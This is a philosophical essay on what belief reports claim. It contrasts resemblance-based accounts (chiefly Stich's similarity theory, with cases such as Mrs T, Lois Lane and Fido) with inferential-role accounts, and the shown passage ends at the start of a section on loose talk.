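# Belief attribution by resemblance and by inferential role

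## What does a belief report claim?

A belief report is a sentence of the form "S believes that p". People use such sentences to attribute beliefs to one another, to animals and sometimes to machines, and to explain or predict what someone does. Philosophers class belief, along with hope, doubt, fear and desire, as a propositional attitude. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* opens with the examples "Galileo believes that the earth moves" and "Pia hopes that it will rain". Philosophers disagree about what these attitudes are, and some doubt that there are any. They also disagree about what makes a report of one correct. Some think it depends on whether the person's state resembles the one the speaker would express by saying "p", while others think it depends on the role the state plays in the person's reasoning and conduct.

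Suppose Ana sees her neighbour Ben set off with a shopping bag and says, "Ben believes that the bakery is open." Ana is the attributor, the person who makes the report, and Ben is its subject. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, calls the words after "that", here "the bakery is open", the content sentence. What Ben believes is the content of his belief, and it determines the conditions under which the belief is true. Ben's state differs from its content, since his sister may be in her own state with the same content and may stay in it after Ben has changed his mind.

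The bakery does not open on Sundays, so the content sentence and Ben's belief are both false, but Ana's report is still true. Few other constructions work like this. Whether the bakery is open determines whether "it is not the case that the bakery is open" is true, but it does not determine whether "Ben believes that the bakery is open" is true. To take Stich's example, Los Angeles is east of Reno, but nobody can work out from that whether the philosopher W. V. Quine believed it. Nor do people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so a report that someone believes one thing can be true while a report that they believe a logical consequence of it is false. It is therefore difficult to explain how Ana describes Ben by uttering a sentence that she does not assert and may well think false.

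### Three questions about one sentence

A belief report raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first, about meaning, is what must be true of Ben for Ana's sentence to be true. The second, about the state itself, is what makes some state of Ben's the belief that the bakery is open, rather than the belief that it is shut or the hope that it is open. The third, about evidence, is what entitles Ana to make the report when she has only seen Ben through a window.

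The difference between what a belief report means and the evidence for it is clearest when people speak of themselves. Ana can tell whether she thinks the bakery is open without watching herself pick up a bag, but to find out whether Ben thinks so, she has to watch him or ask him. The philosopher P. F. Strawson held that a phrase like "is in pain" has the same sense whether a speaker applies it to herself or to someone else, and he asked how it could when the ways of checking are so different. Davies extends the point to "believes that penguins waddle" in *The Mental Simulation Debate*. If the meaning of a report were the evidence for it, the verb would change its sense between "I believe that penguins waddle" and "She believes that penguins waddle", and nobody thinks it does.

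What a belief report means is also a separate question from what beliefs are. The philosopher Heck sees no general reason to accept that "N believes that S" is true only if S, as the attributor uses it, has exactly the content of some belief of N's. A report might be true because it comes close enough for the purpose at hand, and in that case we cannot infer the exact contents of people's beliefs from the reports that are true of them. Stich draws a related distinction between analysing the everyday concept of belief and asking, as a scientist might, what sort of thing falls under the concept.

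Stich uses a thought experiment to examine what makes a state a belief. Surgeons open a man's head and find a tiny screen covered with English sentences. If the sentences are the text of Gibbon's history of Rome, they have nothing to do with what he believes. Suppose instead that the screen shows one sentence for each thing he believes and changes as his beliefs do, so that a line about an elephant appears when he sees one and disappears when it leaves. Stich argues that even this would not be enough to make the sentences his beliefs. If the surgeons could remove the screen without changing his thought or behaviour, the sentences would be an idle by-product of his beliefs. It would be different if his reasoning depended on the screen, so that covering the line "Sven is an Italian" stopped him from concluding that Sven loves pasta. Even an idle screen would be excellent evidence of what he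 believes, since someone who could read it would never report his beliefs falsely, but she would not learn from it what a belief is.

### Belief as a relation to a proposition

Most work on the meaning of belief reports starts from a view that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege in 1892. McKinsey (1999), in *The Semantics of Belief Ascriptions*, calls it the relation theory and argues against it, but grants that it has dominated the subject since Frege. On this view, "Ben believes that the bakery is open" relates Ben to a proposition, much as "Ben owns the bicycle" relates Ben to a bicycle. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. It is true or false, and it belongs to no particular language, so an English sentence and its French translation can express the same one.

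Ordinary speech gives the view a good deal of support. People distinguish between a belief and what is believed: it may be no surprise, given John's schooling, that he believes that war builds character, while what he believes is nonsense. Two people can believe the same thing, and one can doubt what the other believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* adds sentences such as "Jack believes everything Jill believes", which have no content sentence at all and seem to need a stock of things for "everything" to cover. The view also explains why Ben's belief and the sentence "the bakery is open" are true or false together, since on this view both owe their truth or falsity to one proposition. (Stich thinks that propositions are the wrong objects and spends most of his attention on a rival theory, in which the believer stands in a relation to a sentence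 stored in the brain. That theory keeps the two-place form.)

Names raise a problem for the view that a belief report relates a person to a proposition. In the Superman stories, which philosophers treat as fact for this purpose, the reporter Lois Lane does not know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Nearly everyone would accept that Lois believes that Superman is strong and does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. But suppose that a name contributes only the person it names to a sentence. Then "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" ascribe the same property to the same man, so they express the same proposition. If belief reports relate Lois to propositions, "Lois believes that Superman is strong" and "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" must both be true or both be false, yet the first seems true and the second false.

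Frege's solution was that a name inside a belief report stands for a way of thinking of its bearer. Lois has two ways of thinking of one man, so there are two propositions. This account works well for reports about Lois, but it fits other reports badly. If a physicist called Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem", his "I" doesn't indicate how Alice thinks of him, and she certainly does not think of him as "I". Many people may believe the same thing about Smith while each thinks of him differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a follower of Frege could require only a suitably related way of thinking, but concedes that it may be very hard to say what counts as suitable.

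The opposite response is to deny that the swap changes the truth of the report. Naive Russellians, who draw on Bertrand Russell, hold that Lois does believe that Clark Kent is strong. On their view, the report is true but misleading because it suggests that Lois would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong", just as "John is sober today" is misleading if John never drinks. McKinsey replies that belief reports containing names usually don't suggest that the believer would accept the corresponding sentence. In one example, a hotel clerk sees McKinsey's friend Larry, a rumpled philosopher, in the queue and shouts for a guard to throw "the bum" out. "The desk clerk believes that Larry is a street person" is then true, but nobody would think that the clerk would accept "Larry is a street person", since the clerk has never heard Larry's name.

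McKinsey also borrows a case from the philosopher Jonathan Berg that seems to me harder to explain away than either theory allows. Someone watching Superman go about in his office clothes marvels at the disguise and says, "Why, even that clever Lois Lane believes that Superman is a reporter!" The report sounds true there, but the same words sound false in a discussion of which sentences Lois would accept. Lois and her state of mind are the same in both conversations, and only what the speakers want to convey about her has changed.

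### From what someone says to what someone believes

People are sure that Lois lacks the belief about Clark Kent mostly because of what she would say if asked. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) called the rule behind this confidence the disquotational principle: if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to "p" after reflection, then that speaker believes that p. Suppose Ana asks Ben whether the bakery is open, and he thinks for a moment and says that it is. He has assented to the sentence "the bakery is open", so Ana can remove the quotation marks and report that Ben believes that the bakery is open.

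In the rule, a "normal" speaker is one who uses words in their standard meanings and combines them in the standard way. "After reflection" guards against slips and momentary confusion, and "sincerely" rules out lying, acting and irony. The sentence must also mean the same for both parties, which is why Kripke excludes words like "I" and "you". From Ben's assent to "I am hungry", Ana cannot infer that Ben believes that *she* is hungry. For speakers of other languages, Kripke adds the principle that a correct translation of a true sentence is true, so a French speaker's assent to "Dieu existe" supports the English report that she believes that God exists. (Together, the two principles lead to Kripke's puzzle about Pierre, a Frenchman who seems to hold contradictory beliefs about London.) Ana does something like translation even within English, since she has to assume that Ben's words mean what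 hers do. Kripke noticed an awkward consequence for Frege's side. If each speaker attaches a private sense to a name, nobody can simply reuse Lois's words in a report of her beliefs, so the argument from her case, which many philosophers regard as support for Frege, cannot be made in its usual form.

By this principle, Lois's assent to "Superman is strong" and to "Clark Kent is not strong" shows that she believes both. If the names are interchangeable, she believes a proposition and its negation. That looks irrational, but she has made no mistake in reasoning, and further reflection would not put her right. Kripke also states a stronger principle, that a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to "p" if *and only if* he or she believes that p. Under this principle, Lois's refusal to assent to "Clark Kent is strong" shows that she does not believe that he is, while swapping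 the names shows that she does. The contradiction is now in the attributor's description of Lois rather than in her beliefs.

The stronger principle is much easier to doubt than the simple one. A Naive Russellian can answer that Lois's refusal shows only that she does not accept the proposition under one way of taking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares concluding that she does not believe it at all to concluding that Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk there naked. The hotel clerk is also a problem for the principle, since he would not assent to "Larry is a street person" but the report is still true of him. In a *de re* ("about the thing") report like this one, the speaker attributes to the clerk a belief about Larry, that he is a street person, without specifying how the clerk would put it. Kripke had set such reports aside. That restriction is fair,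 but it means a refusal to assent counts against a report only when the report is meant to capture the subject's own way of putting things.

Even the simple principle is less useful for attributing beliefs than one might hope. Without its qualifications it is plainly false. A swindler tells a buyer that the car has never been in an accident, an actor announces that he is the Prince of Denmark, and a man soaked to the skin says that it is lovely weather. A child can recite a Latin prayer perfectly without knowing what it means, and a parrot can do the same in English. With the qualifications, these cases are not counterexamples, because the swindler is not sincere and the child does not use the sentences as a normal speaker would. But then the principle doesn't settle what these speakers believe. It doesn't even follow that the swindler disbelieves what he says, since for all he knows the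 car has never been in an accident. Kripke half expected a reader to find a qualification he had missed, and Salmon's *A Note on Kripke's Puzzle about Belief* adds "under normal circumstances" to the rule.

Sincere speakers who understand their own words can also believe less than one might think, because a person can take a sentence to be true without believing what it expresses. In *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, Stern describes Max, whose friend, a brilliant mathematician, has told him that Goldbach's conjecture is true. Max trusts his friend completely but has no idea what the conjecture is. He will assent to "Goldbach's conjecture is true", and the principle rightly gives the report that he believes that Goldbach's conjecture is true. But it would be wrong to report that he believes that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, even though that is the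 conjecture.

The disquotation principle is also limited by its use of the word "sincerely". To assert something sincerely is, roughly, to assert it because one believes it, and Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, doubts that anyone can explain sincerity without appealing to belief. If he is right, we cannot use the principle to explain what it is to believe that p. Someone who already knows what beliefs are, and can usually tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, can still use it to find out what other people believe.

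A dog that runs to the door at the sound of a key has no sentence to assent to. The principle implies neither that the dog believes that its owner is home nor that it lacks this belief, since even the stronger version covers only normal speakers of a language. Inferring from the dog's silence that it believes nothing requires a further premise. Because the dog provides no wording of its own, the attributor has to choose the content sentence herself ("its owner is home", "someone is coming", "the one who feeds it is here"), and she needs some account of what would make one choice better than another.

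On the resemblance account, a report is correct when the subject's state is similar enough, by the standards of the context, to what the content sentence expresses. In Stich's version, Ana describes Ben's belief by relating it to one that she might have herself and would express by saying "the bakery is open". On the inferential-role account, whose best-known defender is Robert Brandom, what a subject believes depends on what the subject's state follows from, what follows from it and what it leads the subject to do. Ben believes that the bakery is open if, for example, he is ready to conclude that he can buy bread there, gives up the idea when he sees the shutters down, and heads there when he wants a loaf. The resemblance account is mainly about what Ana's report means, and the inferential-role account is mainly about what makes Ben's state the belief that it is, so accepting one does not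 by itself require rejecting the other.

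## How can a report be true because the subject's belief resembles one of ours?

When Ana says, "Ben believes that the bakery is open", she utters the words "the bakery is open" without vouching for them. Quine thought that people who report beliefs are acting. In a passage that Stich quotes in *A Content Theory of Belief*, Quine describes a speaker who works out from someone's remarks and other signs what his state of mind must have been, pretends to be in that state, and says whatever would come naturally to her in it. Quine called this "an essentially dramatic act". People can judge such a performance as better or worse for some purpose, but he saw no hope of a strict standard for when it is faithful. The subject doesn't have to be able to speak, so a speaker can act out the beliefs of a mouse.

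Stich tries to state what Ana claims about Ben when she puts on this performance. He begins with a theory that requires Ben's belief to be identical in content to one Ana might have, and he drops this requirement only when counterexamples require it.

### From identity to similarity

On the theory Stich starts from, the content sentence picks out the belief that Ana would express by uttering it, and Ben has a belief with the same content. But "express" is harder to define than it looks. Ana can report that her uncle believes Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, even though probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted that it is. If a sentence expressed whatever belief has caused people to assert it sincerely, "Buckingham Palace is full of pickles" would probably express no belief.

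Stich therefore asks what would have caused the utterance if it had come about in the usual way. He thinks that most assertions are straightforward and share a typical causal history in which one belief has the central role, though other beliefs contribute. A traveller may say that Ouagadougou is the capital of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) because she thinks someone asked her or has just named the wrong city, but her belief about Ouagadougou helps cause the assertion either way. Stich can now avoid the troublesome word "sincere", but he has to assume that straightforward assertion is a single kind of psychological process. His evidence is the success of lie detectors, which is poor support because people dispute how well they work.

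Ambiguity raises another difficulty. Suppose Charlie is pacing outside a building during working hours, and a colleague explains that he believes his girlfriend has gone to the bank. The words "his girlfriend has gone to the bank" could be about any number of women, and about a riverbank or a financial institution. If the report compared Charlie's belief with everything those words can express, it would be as ambiguous as they are, but nobody on the street would misunderstand it.

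Stich's solution comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of indirect speech. On Davidson's reading, someone who says "Galileo said that the earth moves" utters "the earth moves" as a demonstration, without asserting it, and uses "that" to refer to this utterance. She claims that she and Galileo are "samesayers", which means that something he said has the same content as her utterance. The word "that" works as it does in "When the teacher's back was turned, the boy went like that", where the speaker adds a rude gesture. What a gesture means depends on its surroundings. A sweep of the open palm is a slap if it lands on somebody's cheek, but not if it stays in mid-air. In the same way, the building behind Charlie makes it clear which kind of bank the colleague means. Applied to belief, Davidson's account implies that when Ana makes her report, she claims that Ben has a belief and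 performs a short skit that shows the typical effect of the belief she has in mind.

The remaining requirement is that the two beliefs be identical in content. Stich once hoped to find necessary and sufficient conditions for this identity, but he came to think that there are none. His best-known reason is the case of Mrs T, from *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, an earlier chapter of the same 1983 book. Mrs T was a real woman who worked for his family when he was a child. The assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 had shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she would still explain how it had affected the politics of the day. In her seventies she began to lose her memory. Some weeks before her death, if someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she would answer that he had been assassinated. But she could not say whether he was alive or dead,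 what an assassination was, or whether she had died herself.

Stich supposes, for simplicity, that Mrs T lost only memories and that her reasoning stayed intact. Nearly everyone he asked was sure that by the end she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated. She clearly had believed it before her illness, and there was no moment at which she stopped. Her belief gradually became less like the one other people express with those words. Since two contents are either identical or not, Stich concludes that the relation between her belief and theirs was never identity of content.

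Mrs T's case is also a problem for what Stich calls narrow causal accounts, which classify a belief by how it would interact with stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. On the simplified story, she lost related beliefs, but her belief about McKinley kept all its causal powers. If someone had restored her other memories, it would have combined with them as it always had.

A child who recites "E = mc²" is at the other end of a similar process. Stich asks how much physics his son must know before we can say that he believes that E = mc², and answers "the more the better". He then imagines two television producers choosing questions for a young girl, Alice, whom they want to win a small sum but not the grand prize. One suggests asking her what E equals in Einstein's famous equation, and the other, who has interviewed her, objects that she knows that E = mc². The objection sounds right. But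 in a story in which Alice has to use the equation to solve an important problem, we would say that she does not believe or know that E = mc². Alice is the same in both stories, but judgements of similarity often shift with context. For example, we would judge the Soviet Union to have been more like Canada than Cuba when discussing climate, but more like Cuba when discussing politics.

Stich finds some encouragement in the psychology of concepts. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a chicken and classify it as a bird more quickly, and children learn the more typical examples of a concept first. These results suggest that people often classify things by comparing their features with those of a typical example rather than by using a definition. Stich admits that none of this research bears directly on belief reports. In his final version, Ana's report means roughly that Ben is in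 a belief state similar to the one that would have the central role if she had just said "the bakery is open" in the typical way. The context determines which similarities matter and how close they have to be.

### Three respects of similarity

Stich groups the features that matter most under three headings:

- **Causal-pattern similarity** is the degree to which two beliefs would interact in the same ways with stimuli, with other mental states and with behaviour. It can be partial, since two beliefs may lead to the same conclusions even though different experiences give rise to them.
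- **Ideological similarity** is the degree to which two beliefs sit among similar further beliefs. If Boris and Marie both say that abstract art is bourgeois, they may agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas about abstract art. Whether they count as having similar beliefs depends on which of the two concepts matters in the conversation.
- **Reference similarity** holds when the terms in which the believers would express their beliefs refer to the same things.

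Stich treats causal-pattern similarity as the basic kind. He thinks we look for at least a rough match of this kind before we consider anything else. It includes similarity in inference and action, so his account can consider much of what an inferential-role account uses to identify beliefs. But for Stich, inference and action are respects in which Ben's belief may resemble one of Ana's, and in some conversations they hardly matter.

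To show how the context changes the weights, Stich describes Peter, a shop clerk who is severely red-green colour-blind and does not know it. While putting away Christmas decorations, Peter examines a bright green ball carefully and puts it in the box for red ones. His colleague Greg tells him that he can't really believe the ball is red and that there must be something wrong with his eyes. Greg seems to be right. Later Peter becomes a night attendant at a chemical factory, where he has to throw the red lever if the alarm sounds. It sounds on his first night, but papers are covering the red lever, and Peter throws a green one instead, with disastrous results. It is natural to explain his action by saying that he believed the lever was red. In the shop we are interested in how Peter's beliefs arise from what he sees, and in this respect he is unlike most of us. In the factory we want to explain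 what he did, and his belief led him to act just as anyone would who believed the lever was red.

Stich thinks that a change of context can even make it true again that Mrs T believes McKinley was assassinated. Suppose she sees her husband in a booth, screaming as if from electric shocks. Someone tells her that she can stop the shocks by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich finds it "all but impossible" to deny that she does so because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. This case is less convincing than Peter's, because Mrs T may only believe that the sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is true, just as Max accepted that Goldbach's conjecture was true without knowing what it was. That belief would be enough for her to choose the red button.

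Stich's "Ike" case is about reference. Tom, who lives in the late twentieth century and has little interest in politics, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower from people who always called him "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has picked up a few facts about Reginald Angell-James, a fictional public figure also known as "Ike". Tom and Dick remember the same things, and each would say that Ike was a politician who played a lot of golf. Most people whom Stich asked said that the two men have different beliefs, and they were surer if he added that Angell-James never played golf, so that Dick's belief is false and Tom's is true. A few could "sort of see" why someone might disagree, and one noted psychologist had the opposite intuition. The two beliefs lead to the same inferences and are accompanied by the same related beliefs, so people must be responding to the difference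 in reference.

It also sounds natural to say that Tom believes that Eisenhower was a politician, although Tom has never heard the name "Eisenhower". The report sounds much odder in a story about Tom failing an exam question about Eisenhower. Berg's example of Superman in his office clothes works the same way. A speaker who marvels at the disguise cares about whom Lois's belief is about, and in that respect her belief matches the one the speaker would express by saying "Superman is a reporter". When the conversation is about which sentences Lois would accept, the speaker cares about how her belief affects what she says, and the match fails. The account can therefore explain why "Lois believes that Superman is a reporter" sounds true in one conversation and false in the other, although Lois hasn't changed.

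Sometimes the surrounding beliefs outweigh the history of a name. Boris A. Nogoodnik, a KGB agent, kills an American spy called Grimes and leaves clues that incriminate an émigré named Boris B. Nogoodnik. Grimes recognises his killer and whispers "Boris Nogoodnik did it" to Edgar of the FBI, who has never heard of either man. Edgar follows the clues and soon starts watching the émigré's house. It seems clear that Edgar believes the émigré did it, even though he got the name from Grimes, who meant the agent. Stich points out that Edgar also seems to be referring to the émigré when he says "Boris Nogoodnik". If so, the case suggests that the source of a name does not always settle whom it refers to, rather than that a difference in reference can stop mattering.

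Stich does not claim that his three headings cover everything. The philosopher John Haugeland argued that a computer that answers questions about a text does not really understand it, because it has no concern about who it is as an enduring whole. Stich thinks Haugeland makes this conclusion tempting by discussing embarrassment, guilt and threats to one's self-image, where the difference between the computer and us matters most.

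### Putting weights on the features

For his measure of similarity, Stich refers to the psychologist Amos Tversky, who in 1977 proposed that people judge how alike two things are by matching their features. In Tversky's formula, *A* and *B* are the sets of features that two things have:

s(*A*, *B*) = θ f(*A* ∩ *B*) − α f(*A* − *B*) − β f(*B* − *A*)

The set *A* ∩ *B* contains the features that both things have, *A* − *B* those that only the first has, and *B* − *A* those that only the second has. In the simplest case, f adds up the weights of the features in a set. The coefficients θ, α and β, which are zero or more, determine how much the shared features and each kind of difference count.

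Let *A* be the features of the belief that a physics teacher would express by saying "E = mc²", and let *B* be the features of Alice's belief. The weights below are invented to show how the formula works.

| Feature of the belief | Teacher | Alice | Weight in the quiz | Weight in problem solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads her to say "E = mc²" | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
| Leads her to deny "E = mc⁴" | yes | yes | 3 | 1 |
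| Lets her compute with the equation | yes | no | 0 | 4 |
| Links the equation to other physics | yes | no | 0 | 4 |

If all three coefficients are 1, Alice scores (3 + 3) − (0 + 0) − 0 = 6 in the quiz and (1 + 1) − (4 + 4) − 0 = −6 in problem solving. If a score above zero counts as similar enough, the producer speaks truly when she says that Alice believes that E = mc², but someone who needs Alice to solve the problem would speak falsely by using the same words. The report would also be true in problem solving if the attributor ignored whatever Alice lacks by setting α at 0, because Alice would then score 2. Any odd ideas of Alice's own, such as that E stands for "Einstein", would lower her score through β.

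The example also shows how little the formula settles by itself. With the right weights, it can deliver any verdict about Alice. Unless someone can work out the weights from the context before consulting our intuitions about the report, the account only redescribes those intuitions. Stich says that he has no detailed proposal about how context affects the weights, and he leaves the problem to people who build computer simulations of thinking. (Some philosophers also suspect a regress, since to compare two beliefs by their neighbours, one has to compare the neighbours too.)

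We can still test the account by holding the context fixed and changing the subject. Stich does this with nine imaginary men, Dave¹ to Dave⁹, each of whom suddenly loses more of his ability to reason than the one before. Dave¹ can no longer connect two conditionals. He accepts that if his wife works late she won't feed the dog, and that if she doesn't feed the dog he must, but he does not conclude that he must feed the dog if she works late. Dave² also loses the ability to reason normally with "or". If he thinks his keys are on the desk or in the kitchen, and finds they are not on the desk, he does not conclude that they are in the kitchen. Dave⁸ can't make even the simplest inference. He still affirms that if it is raining he should take his umbrella, but when he comes to believe that it is raining, he does not conclude that he should take it.

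Stich is strongly inclined to say that Dave⁸ no longer believes the conditional, and he finds no clear line between Dave⁸ and Dave¹. We would expect this if reports depend on similarity. But the evidence is Stich's own intuition about imaginary cases, and he warns that intuitions about what people believe can change with how someone asks the question.

### The man who is being attacked by a bear

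The account needs to be modified to fit one kind of report. In an example Stich takes from the philosopher John Perry, a woman sees a bear attacking a man. The man curls up and keeps still, as experts advise, and she explains, "He believes that he is being attacked by a bear." The belief she would express by saying "he is being attacked by a bear" is about the right man, but it would make her run for help. The belief that would make her curl up is the one she would express by saying "I am being attacked by a bear". But she can't report the man's belief by saying "He believes that I am being attacked by a bear", because he has no such belief about her.

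Stich adds a convention for words such as "he", "then" and "there" when they refer to the believer, the time of the belief or the believer's location. The man's belief must have the same reference as the content sentence the observer uttered. To compare causal patterns, we replace "he" with "I", "then" with "now" and "there" with "here", and ask what belief the observer would express with the new sentence. Stich calls this transposed-causal-pattern similarity. Ideological similarity hardly matters in these cases, since the man's beliefs about himself need not resemble the observer's beliefs about him or about herself.

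The repair gives the right result, but the replacement doesn't follow from the idea of similarity, so Stich has to treat it as a separate rule of language.

### Degrees and vagueness

Because similarity comes in degrees, the account implies that a state can count more or less as the belief that the bakery is open, however confident the believer is. One objection is that Ben either believes that the bakery is open or doesn't. Stich replies that grammar has misled the critic. We readily think of height and baldness as matters of degree because English has the words "taller" and "balder", but it has no such form for "couch" or "eggbeater". We could still easily line up a series of objects that starts with an obvious couch and becomes less couch-like with each step, and Mrs T's last years form a series of the same kind.

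The reply seems to remove the objection, but it gives little positive support to the similarity account. Most everyday words have borderline cases, and we don't usually conclude that applying such a word involves a comparison with oneself. Someone who still thought that belief reports require identity of content could say that it is vague which content Mrs T's belief had at each stage of her illness.

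Another objection is that if reports are claims of similarity, they must all be vague, and many are not. A small change in the content sentence can make a true report false, as it did with Lois Lane. Stich answers that "very similar" is a vague expression but can make quite a precise claim on a particular occasion. In his example, a visitor to the National Gallery remarks that a Velázquez portrait of Pope Innocent is very similar to Rembrandt's portrait of a Polish nobleman. The remark is loose, and it would still be true if the nobleman had no earrings. In the gallery's laboratory, an expert who has compared the Rembrandt with a forgery under a microscope says that the two are very similar. She would not have said so if the forger had left out the earrings.

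Stich suggests that reports are most precise when the subject's language and beliefs are close to ours and we want to know exactly what she would say. When the subject is a small child, or when her exact words don't matter, we can change the content sentence a good deal without making the report false. Stich concludes that "believes" has the same sense in reports of how the subject would put things and in *de re* reports like the one about the hotel clerk. He acknowledges that this is a minority position, but the comparison of the two conversations shows that a speaker can be precise without using a special sense of a word.

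### Animals and people with unfamiliar beliefs

Fido chases a squirrel down an alley and loses sight of it. A moment later he is at the foot of an oak tree, craning his neck and barking. Anyone would say that he believes the squirrel is in the tree. A sceptic points out that Fido would have behaved in the same way towards a machine that looked and smelt like a squirrel, and that he has little grasp of the difference between living and non-living things. The sceptic asks how Fido can believe there is a squirrel in the tree if he doesn't know that squirrels are animals. People who accepted the report begin to doubt it.

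Stich sees no way to settle exactly what Fido believes. Fido may wrongly believe that the machine is a squirrel, or rightly believe that it is a "furrel", an invented word for anything Fido can't tell from a squirrel. Stich couldn't tell a wallaby from other creatures shaped like kangaroos either. Unlike Fido, though, he belongs to a language community, and its established use of "wallaby" helps make it true that he believes that wallabies are marsupials.

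Stich (1979) concluded in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* that the question was moot, but four years later he thought this was wrong. On the similarity account, the report about Fido is true in a conversation that requires only a rough match and false in one where the sceptic has raised the standard. We readily say that Bertrand Russell's turkey runs towards its executioner because it believes that it is about to be fed. Yet we hesitate to attribute beliefs to Dave⁸, who reasons much more like us than any turkey does. A rough match is enough in Russell's story, whereas Stich's descriptions of the Daves draw our attention to exactly the inferences they have lost.

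Reports of beliefs that seem absurd cause more trouble. Stich gives the example of the Nuer, a people of East Africa. He says the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard found that they believe a cucumber used in certain sacrifices is an ox. Stich compares Western readers' reaction to this with the reaction of first-year students who hear that Bishop Berkeley thought tables and chairs are made of ideas. The students suspect Berkeley was mad. After a good course on his arguments, they usually change their minds, and a few decide he was right.

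On Stich's account, to understand the report about the Nuer we have to imagine someone saying "this cucumber is an ox" in earnest. The easiest way is to imagine that he has lost his mind. With more effort, and more knowledge of Nuer life, we can imagine that he has different background beliefs that this one fits. Both possibilities undermine the report. If his reasoning is that disordered, we hesitate to describe any of his beliefs in ordinary English. If his background beliefs are that different from ours, his belief isn't very similar to anything we would express by saying "this cucumber is an ox". Stich accepts that our everyday concept of belief gives contradictory answers here, and he does not think a difference in context explains them away. The concept developed to help people deal with their neighbours, who rarely raise the problem. Anthropologists often avoid it by keeping the local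 terms and explaining at length how the beliefs connect with each other and with local practices.

Quine advised translators to suspect a hidden difference in language when people seem to assert something obviously false. This is good advice in the case of the cucumber, because if the Nuer mean only that it takes the place of an ox in the ritual, there was never an absurd belief to report. Stich agrees with the advice, but he would give up translating when the best translation we can find still makes people say absurd things. Davidson drew the more drastic conclusion that if we can't translate what creatures utter or say what they believe, we have no reason to think they have beliefs at all. Stich objects that we could turn into such creatures ourselves, one belief at a time, and still have states that worked like beliefs and guided us successfully. It would not be plausible at any point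 to say that we had just stopped having beliefs.

### Is the concept fit for science?

As Marras summarises it in *Stephen Stich's From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, Stich concludes from this that a scientific psychology should not use the everyday way of telling beliefs apart, because it is too vague and too relative to context and observer. If "S believes that p" compares S with whoever is speaking, psychologists who use such descriptions will have trouble applying them to subjects unlike themselves, such as young children, patients with brain damage, people from distant cultures and animals.

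Suppose someone tells Mrs T that McKinley's grave is in Ohio if he was assassinated, and she concludes that it is there. She has reasoned just as anyone else would. But a law about what people infer from their beliefs does not obviously apply to her if she doesn't believe that McKinley was assassinated. Stich therefore wanted psychologists to use what he called a syntactic theory of mind. They would classify mental states only by how they interact with stimuli, behaviour and one another, and not by what the states are about or which other beliefs the subject has.

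Aydede (1998), in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism*, argues that the syntactic theory has the same problem. Its laws have to distinguish the state behind "McKinley was assassinated" from every other state. The law that takes Mrs T to her conclusion about Ohio can't do this, since it applies to any sentence with the right logical form. The theory also needs laws for particular words, such as a counterpart of the rule that someone who comes to believe something is a cow will typically come to believe it is an animal. Mrs T can no longer make the corresponding step from "assassinated" to "dead". If such laws are needed to identify the state, the theory fails to cover Mrs T in much the same way as everyday descriptions do. The argument is effective against Stich's alternative, but it does not rescue the everyday concept. Aydede concludes only that if Stich's reasons make content unfit for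 science, they make Stich's syntax unfit too.

Aydede also complains that Stich fails to distinguish beliefs from reports of beliefs, and mentions that Jerry Fodor and Michael Devitt made the same criticism. Someone may describe a hill as the one on the left, which is true only from where she is standing, but the hill's height does not depend on her position. In the same way, Ana may use herself as a standard to describe Ben's belief, even if what makes it that belief has nothing to do with her. To use this against Stich, however, the critics need a way of saying what Ben believes that does not depend on a comparison with the speaker.

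Aydede suggests that Stich overlooked one candidate, narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the believer's head. Fodor explained it as a function that gives the truth conditions of a thought for each setting the thinker might be in. Tom and Dick would share the narrow content of their thoughts about Ike, because Tom's thoughts would have been about Angell-James if he had grown up where Dick did. This would deal with the part of the problem that comes from reference, but it would not obviously help with Mrs T, who had lost her other beliefs. Aydede reports that Stich made much the same reply in 1991. By 1994 Fodor had decided that he did not need narrow content.

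Hewson's *Empirical Evidence Regarding the Folk Psychological Concept of Belief* uses experimental evidence to challenge Stich's description of the everyday concept of belief. In *Reply to Egan*, Stich still says that on his book's account, ascriptions of content are vague, sensitive to context and relative to the observer. But he grants that his current position on whether a scientific psychology has a use for such content is "less than clear".

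## How close must a speaker's words be to the belief they express?

To compare Ben's belief with one of Ana's, Stich identifies hers by the words she would use to express it. This works only if her words fit her belief, and often they don't. People round off numbers, exaggerate and speak in metaphors, rarely misleading anyone.

Sperber and Wilson (1986), in *Loose Talk*, try to explain why this does so little harm. They distinguish two ways in which one thing can represent another. A sentence represents the state of affairs that would make it true. But an object can also represent whatever it resembles, as a piece of rope can stand for a snake because of its shape. A translation represents the original by resembling it in content, and a summary does the same less closely. Sperber and Wilson claim that every utterance also represents, by resemblance, the thought that the speaker wants to communicate.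 The utterance is literal if it has the same content as the thought. They treat literalness as one end of a scale that runs down to no resemblance at all, and they think that a hearer can always expect some resemblance but not always the same content.

In *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors*, Sperber and Wilson conclude that no mental mechanism is specific to metaphor. Suppose a mother says to her child, "You're a piglet." On their account, the child treats her remark as he would a rounded number, accepting some of what follows from it and ignoring the rest. The more common view is that speakers follow a rule of literal truthfulness and that metaphors depart from it. According to the philosopher Paul Grice, the child realises that his mother can't mean the remark literally and looks for something related that she could mean, such as that he is a dirty child. Sperber and Wilson object that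 Grice doesn't explain how the child finds the right substitute, and that the substitute loses something, since the mother sounds more indulgent than if she had called him dirty.

### Implications in common

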